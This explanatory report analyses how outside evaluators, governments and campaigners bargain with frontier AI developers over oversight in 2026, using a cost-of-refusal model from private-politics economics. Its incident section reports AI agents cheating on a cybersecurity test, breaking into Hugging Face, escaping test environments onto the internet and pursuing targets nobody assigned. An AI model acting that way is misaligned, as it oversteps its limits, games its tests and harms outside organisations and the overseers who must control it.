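# Third-party intermediaries in negotiations over the oversight of AI developers

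## What it means to negotiate oversight with an AI developer

A handful of companies, usually called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Their models now write software, can break into computer networks and increasingly help to build their own successors, so a growing number of people outside the companies want to check what goes on inside them. An oversight arrangement is an agreement that lets an outsider inspect a developer's models or practices, report on them, or enforce commitments about them. An intermediary is an outside party that stands between the developer and the people who want it overseen. Governments, state attorneys general, employees, investors, campaign groups and specialist testing organisations all act as intermediaries.

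Most of the work of overseeing an AI developer is bargaining. The law determines which cupboards a restaurant inspector may open, but few such laws exist for frontier AI, and the developer holds nearly everything an inspector would want to see.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, proposes that when a model does something alarming during a test, investigators examine transcripts of what it did, interview employees and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The company holds the transcripts and employs the people to be interviewed, and the training conditions are among its most valuable secrets. An outside researcher can pay for the finished product and test how it behaves, but will learn little about why it behaves that way or about models the company has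 not released.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives a few outsiders deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it leaves the company to judge what is too dangerous or too valuable for other people to read, and outsiders would like a share in that judgement.

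Legislators have begun to address third-party oversight. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, it will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them. In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. But the code applies only to companies that sign it, and "adequate" is open to dispute. Neither text specifies which files an evaluator can see from day to day. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still proposing embedded evaluators as a future legal duty. This was the third of five principles for legislation that Mowshowitz (2026)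 discusses in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

An evaluator is an organisation that tests AI models or examines a developer's safety practices. An embedded evaluator has staff who work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and people. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. The comparison fits the daily work but leaves out a difference in authority. A bank supervisor answers to the regulator and cannot be removed by the bank, while an evaluator works inside an AI company because the company agreed to let it in.

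### Pressers, brokers, inspectors and guarantors

Outside parties play four roles in these negotiations. One is the presser, who makes it harder to refuse. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, did this when he said publicly that the industry was gambling with people's lives. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a podcast episode recorded that month, the writer Jasmine Sun said his post had spread far beyond the usual AI safety audience, and that the singer Sheryl Crow was posting about it.

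A broker helps the parties find terms that all of them will sign. The White House acted as a broker in September, when the heads of several developers signed an accord there that committed them to outside auditors. An inspector examines a developer and reports the findings. METR is the clearest example, with six employees who now have company hardware, office space and internal tools at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. A guarantor backs a promise so that breaking it has consequences. Illinois will become a guarantor in 2028, but only for audits, and embedded evaluators do not yet have one.

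One body can do several of these jobs. The federal government brokered the accord while the Federal Trade Commission, its consumer-protection and competition agency, pressed the same companies with an industry-wide probe. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, does something similar on a small scale. It acted as a broker when it published, with 47 co-authors, a framework that defines four levels of assurance for AI audits, which gives developers and auditors a common vocabulary for bargaining. It also pressed developers by endorsing the Illinois bill. These jobs interfere with each other, because a developer has reason to hesitate before opening its files to an organisation that campaigns against it.

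How far any of these parties gets depends largely on two things. The first is standing, the recognised power to make a company answer, which can come from law, ownership, labour, custom or public attention. Standing makes it harder for a company to refuse oversight. Illinois has it by law, and a large shareholder has it by ownership. Coxon had it first as an employee and then through public attention, for as long as people kept listening.

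A party accepts oversight more easily when it trusts the intermediary to report truthfully and keep to the agreed limits. The company and the public may trust different people. The company worries mostly about the limits, especially whether the intermediary will pass its secrets to a competitor, while the public worries about truthfulness, above all whether the intermediary will report bad findings. When Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, the two already ran a joint business group. A history like that may reassure Anthropic, but it did not reassure the group of evaluators who argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

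METR has a good deal of trust on both sides (ChinaTalk billed it as a "monopoly on trust") but almost no standing, since it cannot make a company do anything. Few parties have much of both, because the things that give a party standing, such as a subpoena or a public resignation, also make a company wary of letting that party in.

### The incidents and pledges of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for other developers. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got out of their cybersecurity test environments, onto the open internet and into the systems of outside organisations. METR examined the first case and has taken on the second.

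OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the production ChatGPT setup, and Anthropic thought the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Both may well be right, but these claims came from the companies whose models had misbehaved, and an ordinary reader had no way to check them.

Public opinion was already shifting. A letter calling on the industry to pace itself appeared in July. According to Sun on ChinaTalk, politicians in mid-August were mostly talking about data centres, which had angered many people, and this anger then merged with alarm about misbehaving agents. Coxon resigned in September.

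In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face attack had gone after targets that nobody had given them, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

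Amodei's plan had three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination between governments worldwide. Anthropic took on only the first, and Amodei said it was "unilaterally committing to this step now". It promised "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", and gave METR as an example. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents", and help to assess alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended. That assessment would cover "not just completed AI models but training pipelines and processes".

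Amodei also said that evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, with "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have" (quoted in International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*). They would have direct access to employees and could publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* later contrasted that phrase with what the companies were asking for in private. Anthropic would keep a redaction right. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), it could remove sensitive material from a report before publication, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

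Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, answered the same day on X. "Committing to having independent evaluators with employee-like access is a great idea", he wrote, "and we will do the same." He added that OpenAI would have more to share soon. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026) reproduces the post in full, next to Amodei's announcement on X. The announcement uses the phrase "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", while the essay uses "ongoing" and "employee-like".

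The two pledges differ in scope. Altman's covers access but does not mention publication. OpenAI addressed publication some days later, when it said that assessors should have "editorial independence". "Employee-like" is also imprecise, since employees differ greatly in what they can open. Only Amodei tied the term to a particular group of employees, and he qualified it with "mostly". These are small points of wording, but there was little else to hold either man to, because both pledges were voluntary public commitments with no agreed penalty for breaking them.

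Serious bargaining began after the announcements. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. METR's team began work inside Anthropic in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's agreements but judged that they fell short of Altman's promise.

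Some critics objected to the whole arrangement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and pointed out that the man proposing the rules ran the company that was winning the race and preparing to go public. His objection is a good reason to want someone with standing in the negotiations, but a weaker reason to turn down the access in the meantime. Mowshowitz, who does not admire the companies' terms, thought people should be glad of OpenAI's agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to sign them.

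### What a developer can grant, and what it fears

A developer can offer roughly four things. Access gets most of the attention, and it ranges from a few days with a finished model to the training data, the source code, the monitoring records and conversations with the engineers. According to Reuters, the companies worry that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, and the parties have discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once. Both precautions weaken the inspection. For example, an engineer may speak less freely with a company observer in the room.

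An evaluator needs separate permission to publish, and without it can see everything and still be unable to tell anyone. When METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR approved the final text. Companies have a legitimate interest in controlling what is published, because the information a reader needs to judge a model's risk can also be what they regard as crucial intellectual property. They also want to avoid bad publicity. Reuters noted that the companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations, with public share offerings in view. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the share price.

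The third thing is a changed decision. A thorough, public report may not change a release date. Here the company fears delay, and the evidence on whether it will accept one is mixed. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports, from Amodei's statement of 30 November, that Anthropic postponed the preliminary training of its next model until January 2027 to meet safety and security goals. That is a real concession, though Amodei presented it as Anthropic's own choice and not an evaluator's requirement. Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November.

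Penalties are the scarcest part of oversight agreements. They turn a voluntary commitment into a binding one, which a court, an arbitrator or a contract partner can enforce. At least some of the enforceable promises that do exist bind the evaluator rather than the developer. Reuters saw a contract under which an evaluator may not publish confidential information without the developer's consent. An evaluator who breaks that clause can face legal action, whereas OpenAI faced a critical blog post when it signed terms that looked weaker than Altman's pledge.

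The fear of losing ground to rivals underlies all four, and helps explain why Amodei offered access alone but made limits on the pace of development depend on other companies. As Infobae put it, letting others verify what Anthropic does is not the same as slowing down. Letting METR in takes some staff time and risks some embarrassment, whereas slowing down alone could lose Anthropic its lead. Joint limits would slow rivals too, but competitors who agree to hold back a product risk antitrust trouble, and Amodei wants a waiver from the US government before they try. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, adds that companies in Europe have nobody to ask for one. Amodei was willing to offer access alone, but he still called on governments to require the other frontier companies to match it.

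## What makes a company agree to oversight

Amodei offered access alone and refused to slow down alone, and both choices make sense if he was comparing what it would cost to agree with what it would cost to refuse. A short rule puts the two costs side by side. It is a simplification for illustration, boiled down from the economics of activist campaigns, and nobody should expect to find it on a whiteboard at OpenAI. A company accepts oversight when

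c + k ≤ p × L

Accepting oversight harms a company by c, which covers leaked secrets, delayed releases and the embarrassment of bad findings, and by k, the ground it loses to rivals who refuse. The company weighs these against pL, where p is the chance that somebody punishes a refusal and L is the company's loss if they do, perhaps through a lawsuit or the departure of customers. L is the outsiders' leverage, but the company discounts it by p, so even a ruinous penalty has little influence if nobody expects it to be imposed.

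Suppose a developer estimates c at $25 million, k at $15 million, p at 0.1 and L at $300 million. Agreeing costs it $40 million and refusing costs an expected $30 million, so it refuses. Any of three changes would reverse the decision.

| What changes | Cost of accepting ($m) | Expected cost of refusing ($m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 + 15 = 40 | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | Refuse |
| p rises to 0.2 | 25 + 15 = 40 | 0.2 × 300 = 60 | Accept |
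| c falls to 10 | 10 + 15 = 25 | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | Accept |
| Rivals accept too, so k = 0 | 25 + 0 = 25 | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | Accept |

A third party with standing can put pressure on a company to agree to oversight, for example by opening an investigation. A third party the company trusts makes agreeing less risky, because the company believes the third party's confidentiality terms will hold. When rivals sign together, as garment brands have done, agreeing doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others.

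Some of these changes are more robust than others. Lowering c or removing k leaves the developer only $5 million better off for accepting, and it would refuse again if p then fell from 0.1 to 0.08. If p were zero, the developer would refuse at any cost above zero, and even the most trusted inspector could not lower c enough. Trust in the inspector can therefore secure agreement only while someone keeps up some pressure. Raising p to 0.2 leaves the developer $20 million better off for accepting, which gives outsiders room to ask for more, such as a firmer right to publish.

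A developer's fallback, as negotiation theorists would call it, is what it gets if the talks collapse. Outsiders have a fallback too. An evaluator that walks away can still test released models and call for legislation, but it can no longer see what happens inside the company. This poor fallback helps explain why evaluators sign terms they dislike.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions. Terms like these greatly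 reduce the burden of oversight on a company, but mostly by giving the public less information.

A track record can lower c without that sacrifice. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms until they have established a working relationship, while evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish.

### Private politics

The economist David Baron worked out much of the theory behind the rule. *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron, 2001) describes an activist who tries to change how a firm operates, and whose influence comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. In private politics, unlike public politics, the activist goes straight to the firm, bypassing legislatures, agencies and courts. Greenpeace did this when it targeted Coca-Cola over HFCs,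 the greenhouse gases in its refrigeration equipment. With international media attention looming, Coca-Cola announced that it would stop using them by the 2004 Athens Olympics (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2003).

Baron distinguishes three reasons why a firm might make concessions: profit, altruism and threats. These motives can look the same from outside at first. The difference shows later, because a firm that conceded only under threat has no reason to continue once the threat fades.

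Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, turned the idea into a formal model. The activist makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer consisting of a demand, a reward r for meeting it and a harm h for refusing. If π(x₀) is the firm's profit under its current practices and π(x_D) its profit after it meets the demand, the firm concedes only if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x₀) − h

In other words, the firm agrees only if the profit it gives up is no greater than r + h, the reward plus the harm. That lost profit corresponds to c + k, since Baron and Diermeier include any advantage to competitors in it, and h corresponds to L. In a footnote, they weight both the reward and the harm by the chance that the activist can raise the money to deliver them. The simpler rule uses p for this weight and leaves out the reward.

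In this model the activist keeps raising the demand until the firm barely prefers to concede. The firm therefore ends up worse off than before the campaign whether or not it concedes, and Baron and Diermeier liken the arrangement to extortion. A firm in that position will look hard for a less damaging way to end the pressure.

The model also explains why campaigns rely so much more on threats than on praise. An activist pays for the reward only if the firm gives in, and pays to inflict the harm only if it does not. If the firm will probably give in, a large threat is cheap because the activist will seldom have to carry it out. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the ratio of reward to harm is (1 − q)β / (qα), where q is the chance that the firm is the type that gives in, α is how expensive rewards are to provide and β is how expensive harm is to inflict. If rewards and harm are equally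 expensive and q is 0.8, the threatened harm is four times the promised reward. In practice, rewards also tend to cost more than harm, since somebody may have to keep auditing the firms that hold a seal of approval.

Campaigners choose their targets by the same logic. When the Rainforest Action Network, a campaign group, wanted a US carmaker to act on climate change, it chose Ford over General Motors, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had one prominent brand to attack, other groups were already campaigning against it, and it had the worst average fuel economy of the US carmakers. Its chairman, Bill Ford, was also known to sympathise with environmental causes.

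By this reasoning, a developer that has promised access is a better target than one that has promised nothing. Companies can see this, which is a problem for anyone who wants them to promise more. Baron and Diermeier show that a firm inclined to concede may imitate a stubborn one, fighting lawsuits and resisting regulators so that activists will go easier on it.

One activist group can threaten a company while another reassures it. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron, 2012) treats confrontation and cooperation as two strategies for getting firms to provide social benefits. *Extending Nonmarket Strategy* gives the example of Staples, an office-supplies retailer that found Greenpeace a more appealing partner because of pressure from RAN. In terms of the rule, RAN raised p × L and Greenpeace offered a lower c. An evaluator that never campaigns can likewise benefit from pressure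 by campaigners it has no ties to.

### Whose request gets a hearing

Baron and Diermeier assume the firm is already paying attention to the activist. *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997) examines how outsiders get that attention. It classifies people with a stake in a firm by three attributes. Power is the ability to make the firm do something it otherwise would not do, legitimacy is having a claim that society regards as proper, and urgency is having a claim that cannot wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a claimant, the more attention they give it.

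Standing covers most of power and legitimacy. Urgency is the attribute that changed in the summer of 2026. Before July, evaluators who wanted deeper access had a legitimate claim but little power. The Hugging Face attack gave them no new power, but it made their claim urgent, and the September pledges would have been unlikely in a quiet year. As urgency fades, p falls, so a company may lose interest if an intermediary takes six months to draft its terms.

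### The rival who refuses

Outsiders don't know how large k is, and for a frontier developer it may be the largest term in the rule. The first firm to concede takes on costs that its competitors avoid, and Baron and Diermeier add that those competitors may also become more aggressive once they see that the firm is weaker.

If the first firm thinks the activist will target its rivals next, it can treat its disadvantage as temporary. In the example, a developer that saw a two-in-three chance of its rivals having to follow at once would count k as $5 million instead of $15 million. Accepting would then cost $30 million, the same as refusing, which is just enough for the developer to agree.

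Once a firm concedes, it also has an interest in its competitors conceding. RAN campaigned against Citigroup for three years over its financing of environmentally damaging projects. After Citigroup gave in, its chief executive, Charles Prince, offered to call RAN's next two targets, Bank of America and JP Morgan Chase, and urge them to do the same. RAN accepted. Amodei's request that governments require the same access from his competitors fits this pattern. The request may be sincere, and granting it would also lower k.

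Rivalry between firms can also help outsiders. Suppose a group can afford to campaign against only one of two similar firms. Each firm then has reason to do slightly more than the other to avoid being the target, so both improve their practices, though both would prefer that neither did. Baron and Diermeier claim in a draft that each firm goes further than a campaign would have pushed it. Under their own formulas, each firm changes somewhat less than it would in a campaign, but two firms change instead of one.

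Firms can escape this race by acting together. The American forest products industry set up a stewardship standard, the Sustainable Forest Initiative, and over 90 percent of the industry association's members take part. Citigroup and three other banks drew up the Equator Principles for financing projects in sensitive areas. A joint standard removes k for everyone who signs, but the signatories can settle on terms weak enough for the least willing of them to accept. The White House accord of September 2026 is one page long, and Reuters pointed out that it did not specify how to conduct the independent reviews.

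### Calling off the pressure

A threat works only if the company can avoid it by complying. The developer facing a p of 0.2 accepts because accepting costs $40 million and refusing has an expected cost of $60 million. If it expects a one-in-ten chance of the same $300 million loss after accepting, the expected cost of accepting rises to $70 million, and it refuses. Doubling the pressure then achieves nothing, because the company faces part of it whatever it does.

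Baron and Diermeier describe a hold-up problem between activists and firms. If a firm improves its practices in advance and the activist cannot commit to leaving it alone, the activist raises its demand by the amount the firm has already conceded. The firm foresees this and does nothing. If the activist can credibly promise to stay away, the firm can forestall a campaign with less than half the change that the campaign would have demanded. The same problem arises during a campaign. A firm will fight if it expects a winning activist to press for everything it can get, but may concede at the start if it expects moderate terms.

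No court will enforce an activist group's promise to stop attacking a company that agrees to oversight, so the promise has to rest on the group's reputation. Activist groups are better placed to build a reputation for keeping promises than the companies they target, because a group runs many campaigns and most companies face few. But a group can speak only for itself, and another may attack the company the next day.

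An intermediary can't easily offer an AI developer relief from outside pressure in return for accepting oversight. In 2026 the pressure on OpenAI came from federal investigators, researchers, journalists and a frightened public, and nobody could offer to end all of it. OpenAI had no legal duty to let METR and Redwood examine the Hugging Face attack. When they published their 91-page report, alarm began spreading within hours, and according to the newsletter Platformer the report revived attention to the whole story. The evaluators praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but that was a small benefit compared with a week of frightening headlines.

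Inspectors should not secure a company's agreement by going easy on it. An intermediary should be able to lift the penalty for refusing oversight, but bad findings have to be disclosed regardless, or the oversight is worthless. Lifting penalties and softening findings are hard to keep separate when the same organisation needs to be invited back. METR and Redwood told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted their report.

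METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also discloses the terms of an earlier pilot with several companies. METR sent participants a draft a week before publication as notice, without asking for their approval. It also offered them a "silent exit option" because its work depends on good relations with them. The exit option is more worrying because, although it makes joining less risky, a company that can leave without anyone hearing of it faces no penalty for leaving, so p is close to zero just when an evaluator might need it.

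### Where the rule breaks down

The rule treats a company as one person with one set of interests. In practice, the legal department may worry about c while the safety team would welcome the evaluators, and recruiters may be the first to feel L. Ford shows how far apart the views within a company can be. Its chairman was sympathetic enough for RAN to count on him, and the company had pledged to improve the fuel economy of its SUVs by 25 percent by 2005, but it abandoned the goal because demand for large SUVs was surging. An intermediary that has persuaded the chief executive may still have to persuade much of the rest of the company.

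Leaders also care about things other than money. Baron and Diermeier allow for firms that refuse on principle to yield to coercion, even when yielding would cost little, and more pressure on such a firm has no effect. Other firms see a benefit in oversight itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), published well before the Hugging Face attack, gives three reasons for inviting outside testers: validating its safety claims, protecting against blind spots and building trust. A company's account of its own motives deserves some scepticism, but the benefit is plausible because OpenAI said that the findings of the 2026 pilot had helped it strengthen its safeguards. In the example, a benefit worth $10 million would be enough to persuade the developer to accept with no change in pressure.

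Everyone has to guess p, the chance of a future punishment. The developer in the example agrees to oversight once p passes about 0.13, but no one can estimate p that finely. A campaigner who puts p at 0.2 and a company that puts it at 0.1 can both be reasonable, and their talks will fail. Companies may also learn from each other's cases. Citigroup held out for three years, JP Morgan Chase for one, and Bank of America conceded immediately.

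Events outside campaigners' control can change p a lot. Baron and Diermeier quote a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who attributed RAN's success with the banks to three years of financial scandal, which had left the banks without the credibility to resist. RAN had started its campaign two years before those scandals became public. Similarly, groups were already asking for access to AI developers when the agents got loose.

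Outsiders should worry most that a company will accept oversight in name only. Under the rule, a company either accepts or refuses, but in practice it can choose how much to accept. If full access costs the developer $40 million, a token version costs $5 million and refusing costs $60 million, the token version is the cheapest choice unless outsiders can tell the difference and keep pressing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the new arrangements "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are covertly working against their developers, is now one of OpenAI's four assessors.

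A company can also change the promise it wants people to judge it by. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presented its November agreements as living up to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He hoped the pilot would lead to the fuller pledge. Apollo plans to publish two reports from its four months inside the company, each listing the questions it could not assess.

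## Governments, attorneys general and courts

Unless someone can make it do more, a company can accept oversight in name only. Public bodies seem well placed to do this because they can demand records, impose fines and ask a judge to change how a company operates, but governments have mostly relied on requests to AI developers. Their methods range from summit pledges to lawsuits, and companies have agreed most readily when they had least to lose.

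### Pledges without penalties

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments hosted a summit in Seoul, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025, setting thresholds at which it considered a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The promise about outsiders was much weaker, because companies had to explain only how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public took part in assessing the risks, and a company could comply by explaining that none of them did.

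The hosts in Seoul made no threats, and nobody could enforce the pledge. xAI had only a draft safety framework ready for Paris, missed its own deadline for finishing it and published the final version in August 2025, without penalty. Even so, the pledge seems to have changed what companies did. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks before Seoul, but about a dozen companies had by the end of 2025. After Seoul, California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with civil penalties if they don't. The law was probably easier to pass because the companies were already writing frameworks.

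The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is more definite about outsiders. (The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" as its official term for AI.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking into other systems.
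2. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes what doesn't.
3. An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work properly.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process and receives the reports of the internal team and the auditor.

The auditor's job is to examine the controls. Nothing in the four layers gives the auditor a say in whether a company should release a model, or guarantees the public a copy of the report.

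The signatories had little to fear if they ignored the commitments. They agreed only that it might make sense "over time" to turn them into law, and the administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation. President Trump called the pact "morally binding", but *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, found no formal enforcement mechanism. Even those involved differed on what the companies had agreed to. According to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), Amodei told reporters that the pact was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote as though it had settled the matter.

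Signing together spared the six companies the worry about rivals, but it may add to their antitrust risk. They agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring notes that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set dates. According to a White House statement that Reuters reported, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

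The dates are an improvement because outsiders can now tell when a company is late. But a late company will still face only embarrassment, and a company that only aims to hold a meeting by a given date cannot really be late. A company could also meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it a narrow scope.

### Testing before release

A government can also offer a developer expert testing of its models. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The United States created a counterpart in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have specialists who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. They can also draw on classified knowledge that few companies have.

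Developers were slow to give government AI safety institutes access to their models. In April 2024, five months after Britain's first AI safety summit, Politico reported that Google DeepMind was the only leading developer to have given the British institute anything close to pre-release access. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release.

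The companies benefited from this oversight. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and that an attacker could have combined them to get past its protections. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. When the inspector finds faults free of charge and keeps the company's secrets, the company's loss from accepting (c in the rule) is small, and it may even gain. That explains why companies agree to this sort of oversight under so little pressure.

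Neither institute can make a company submit a model or stop it from releasing one. The United States kept to this pattern in June 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), a personal blog post, companies may submit a model up to 30 days before release. The scheme has rules on confidentiality and insider risk and protects companies' intellectual property. Officials went over the terms with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the start of August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the scheme stayed voluntary. The public learns only what the company and the government choose to publish.

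### A voluntary code with a law behind it

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but it sets out one way to comply with the AI Act, which binds every company that offers general-purpose AI models in the EU, whether or not it signs the Code.

The European Commission appointed thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, to write the Code. They included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Nearly a thousand people from AI companies, universities, civil society groups and rights holders' organisations took part. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, more than two months late.

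These chairs were conveners with no power over the companies, but they had a deadline that everyone involved believed in. The Act's duties for general-purpose models would apply from 2 August 2025 with or without a code, and if the drafting failed, the Commission could impose its own common rules. Companies that disliked the draft had to compare it with what the Commission might write, and most concluded that they were better off negotiating with the chairs.

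Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the big developers had their own workshops with the chairs while civil society groups were limited to large online meetings. The final text shows some signs of compromise. The requirement for independent evaluators lapses if a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any.

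OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers from August 2026, by up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, twice the loss in the earlier worked example. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, can still be fined and has to prove its compliance some other way. Few companies refused, probably because the Act put pressure on them and the Code made compliance cheaper and more predictable.

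### The say over OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a different kind of leverage over OpenAI because they had a say over a transaction it badly wanted. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the nonprofit controlled. In December 2024 it proposed turning the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and leaving the nonprofit with a separate charitable role. Investors wanted a more ordinary company that could eventually sell shares to the public.

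Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI, these are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Either attorney general could have gone to court to stop OpenAI's restructuring, so the threat of legal action was credible.

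Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024 and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse the plan. She worked with Rob Bonta, her counterpart in California. After they intervened, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control of the new company. Negotiations continued until late October, when Jennings said in a statement that she did not object and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding. The main terms below come from the memorandum (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). The weak points come partly from the memorandum and partly from Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), an assessment by a coalition that had opposed the restructuring.

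| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Control | The nonprofit's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in a year; the nonprofit can give up the special shares that carry its rights |
| Priorities | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits | The duty does not clearly reach other decisions, such as lobbying |
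| Safety and Security Committee | This committee of the nonprofit can require safety measures and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it | A document from September 2024 that OpenAI has not published defines the committee's powers |
| Separate directors | The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board, and at least one more such director joins within a year | Everyone else can sit on both boards |
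| Information | Senior executives are available to meet the attorney general's office quarterly and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year; the company publishes an annual report | OpenAI helps to set the agenda, and the office gets no right to inspect models |
| Notice | The nonprofit gives 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, weaker rights for its special shares or a headquarters outside California | Notice gives the attorney general time to object but no automatic veto |
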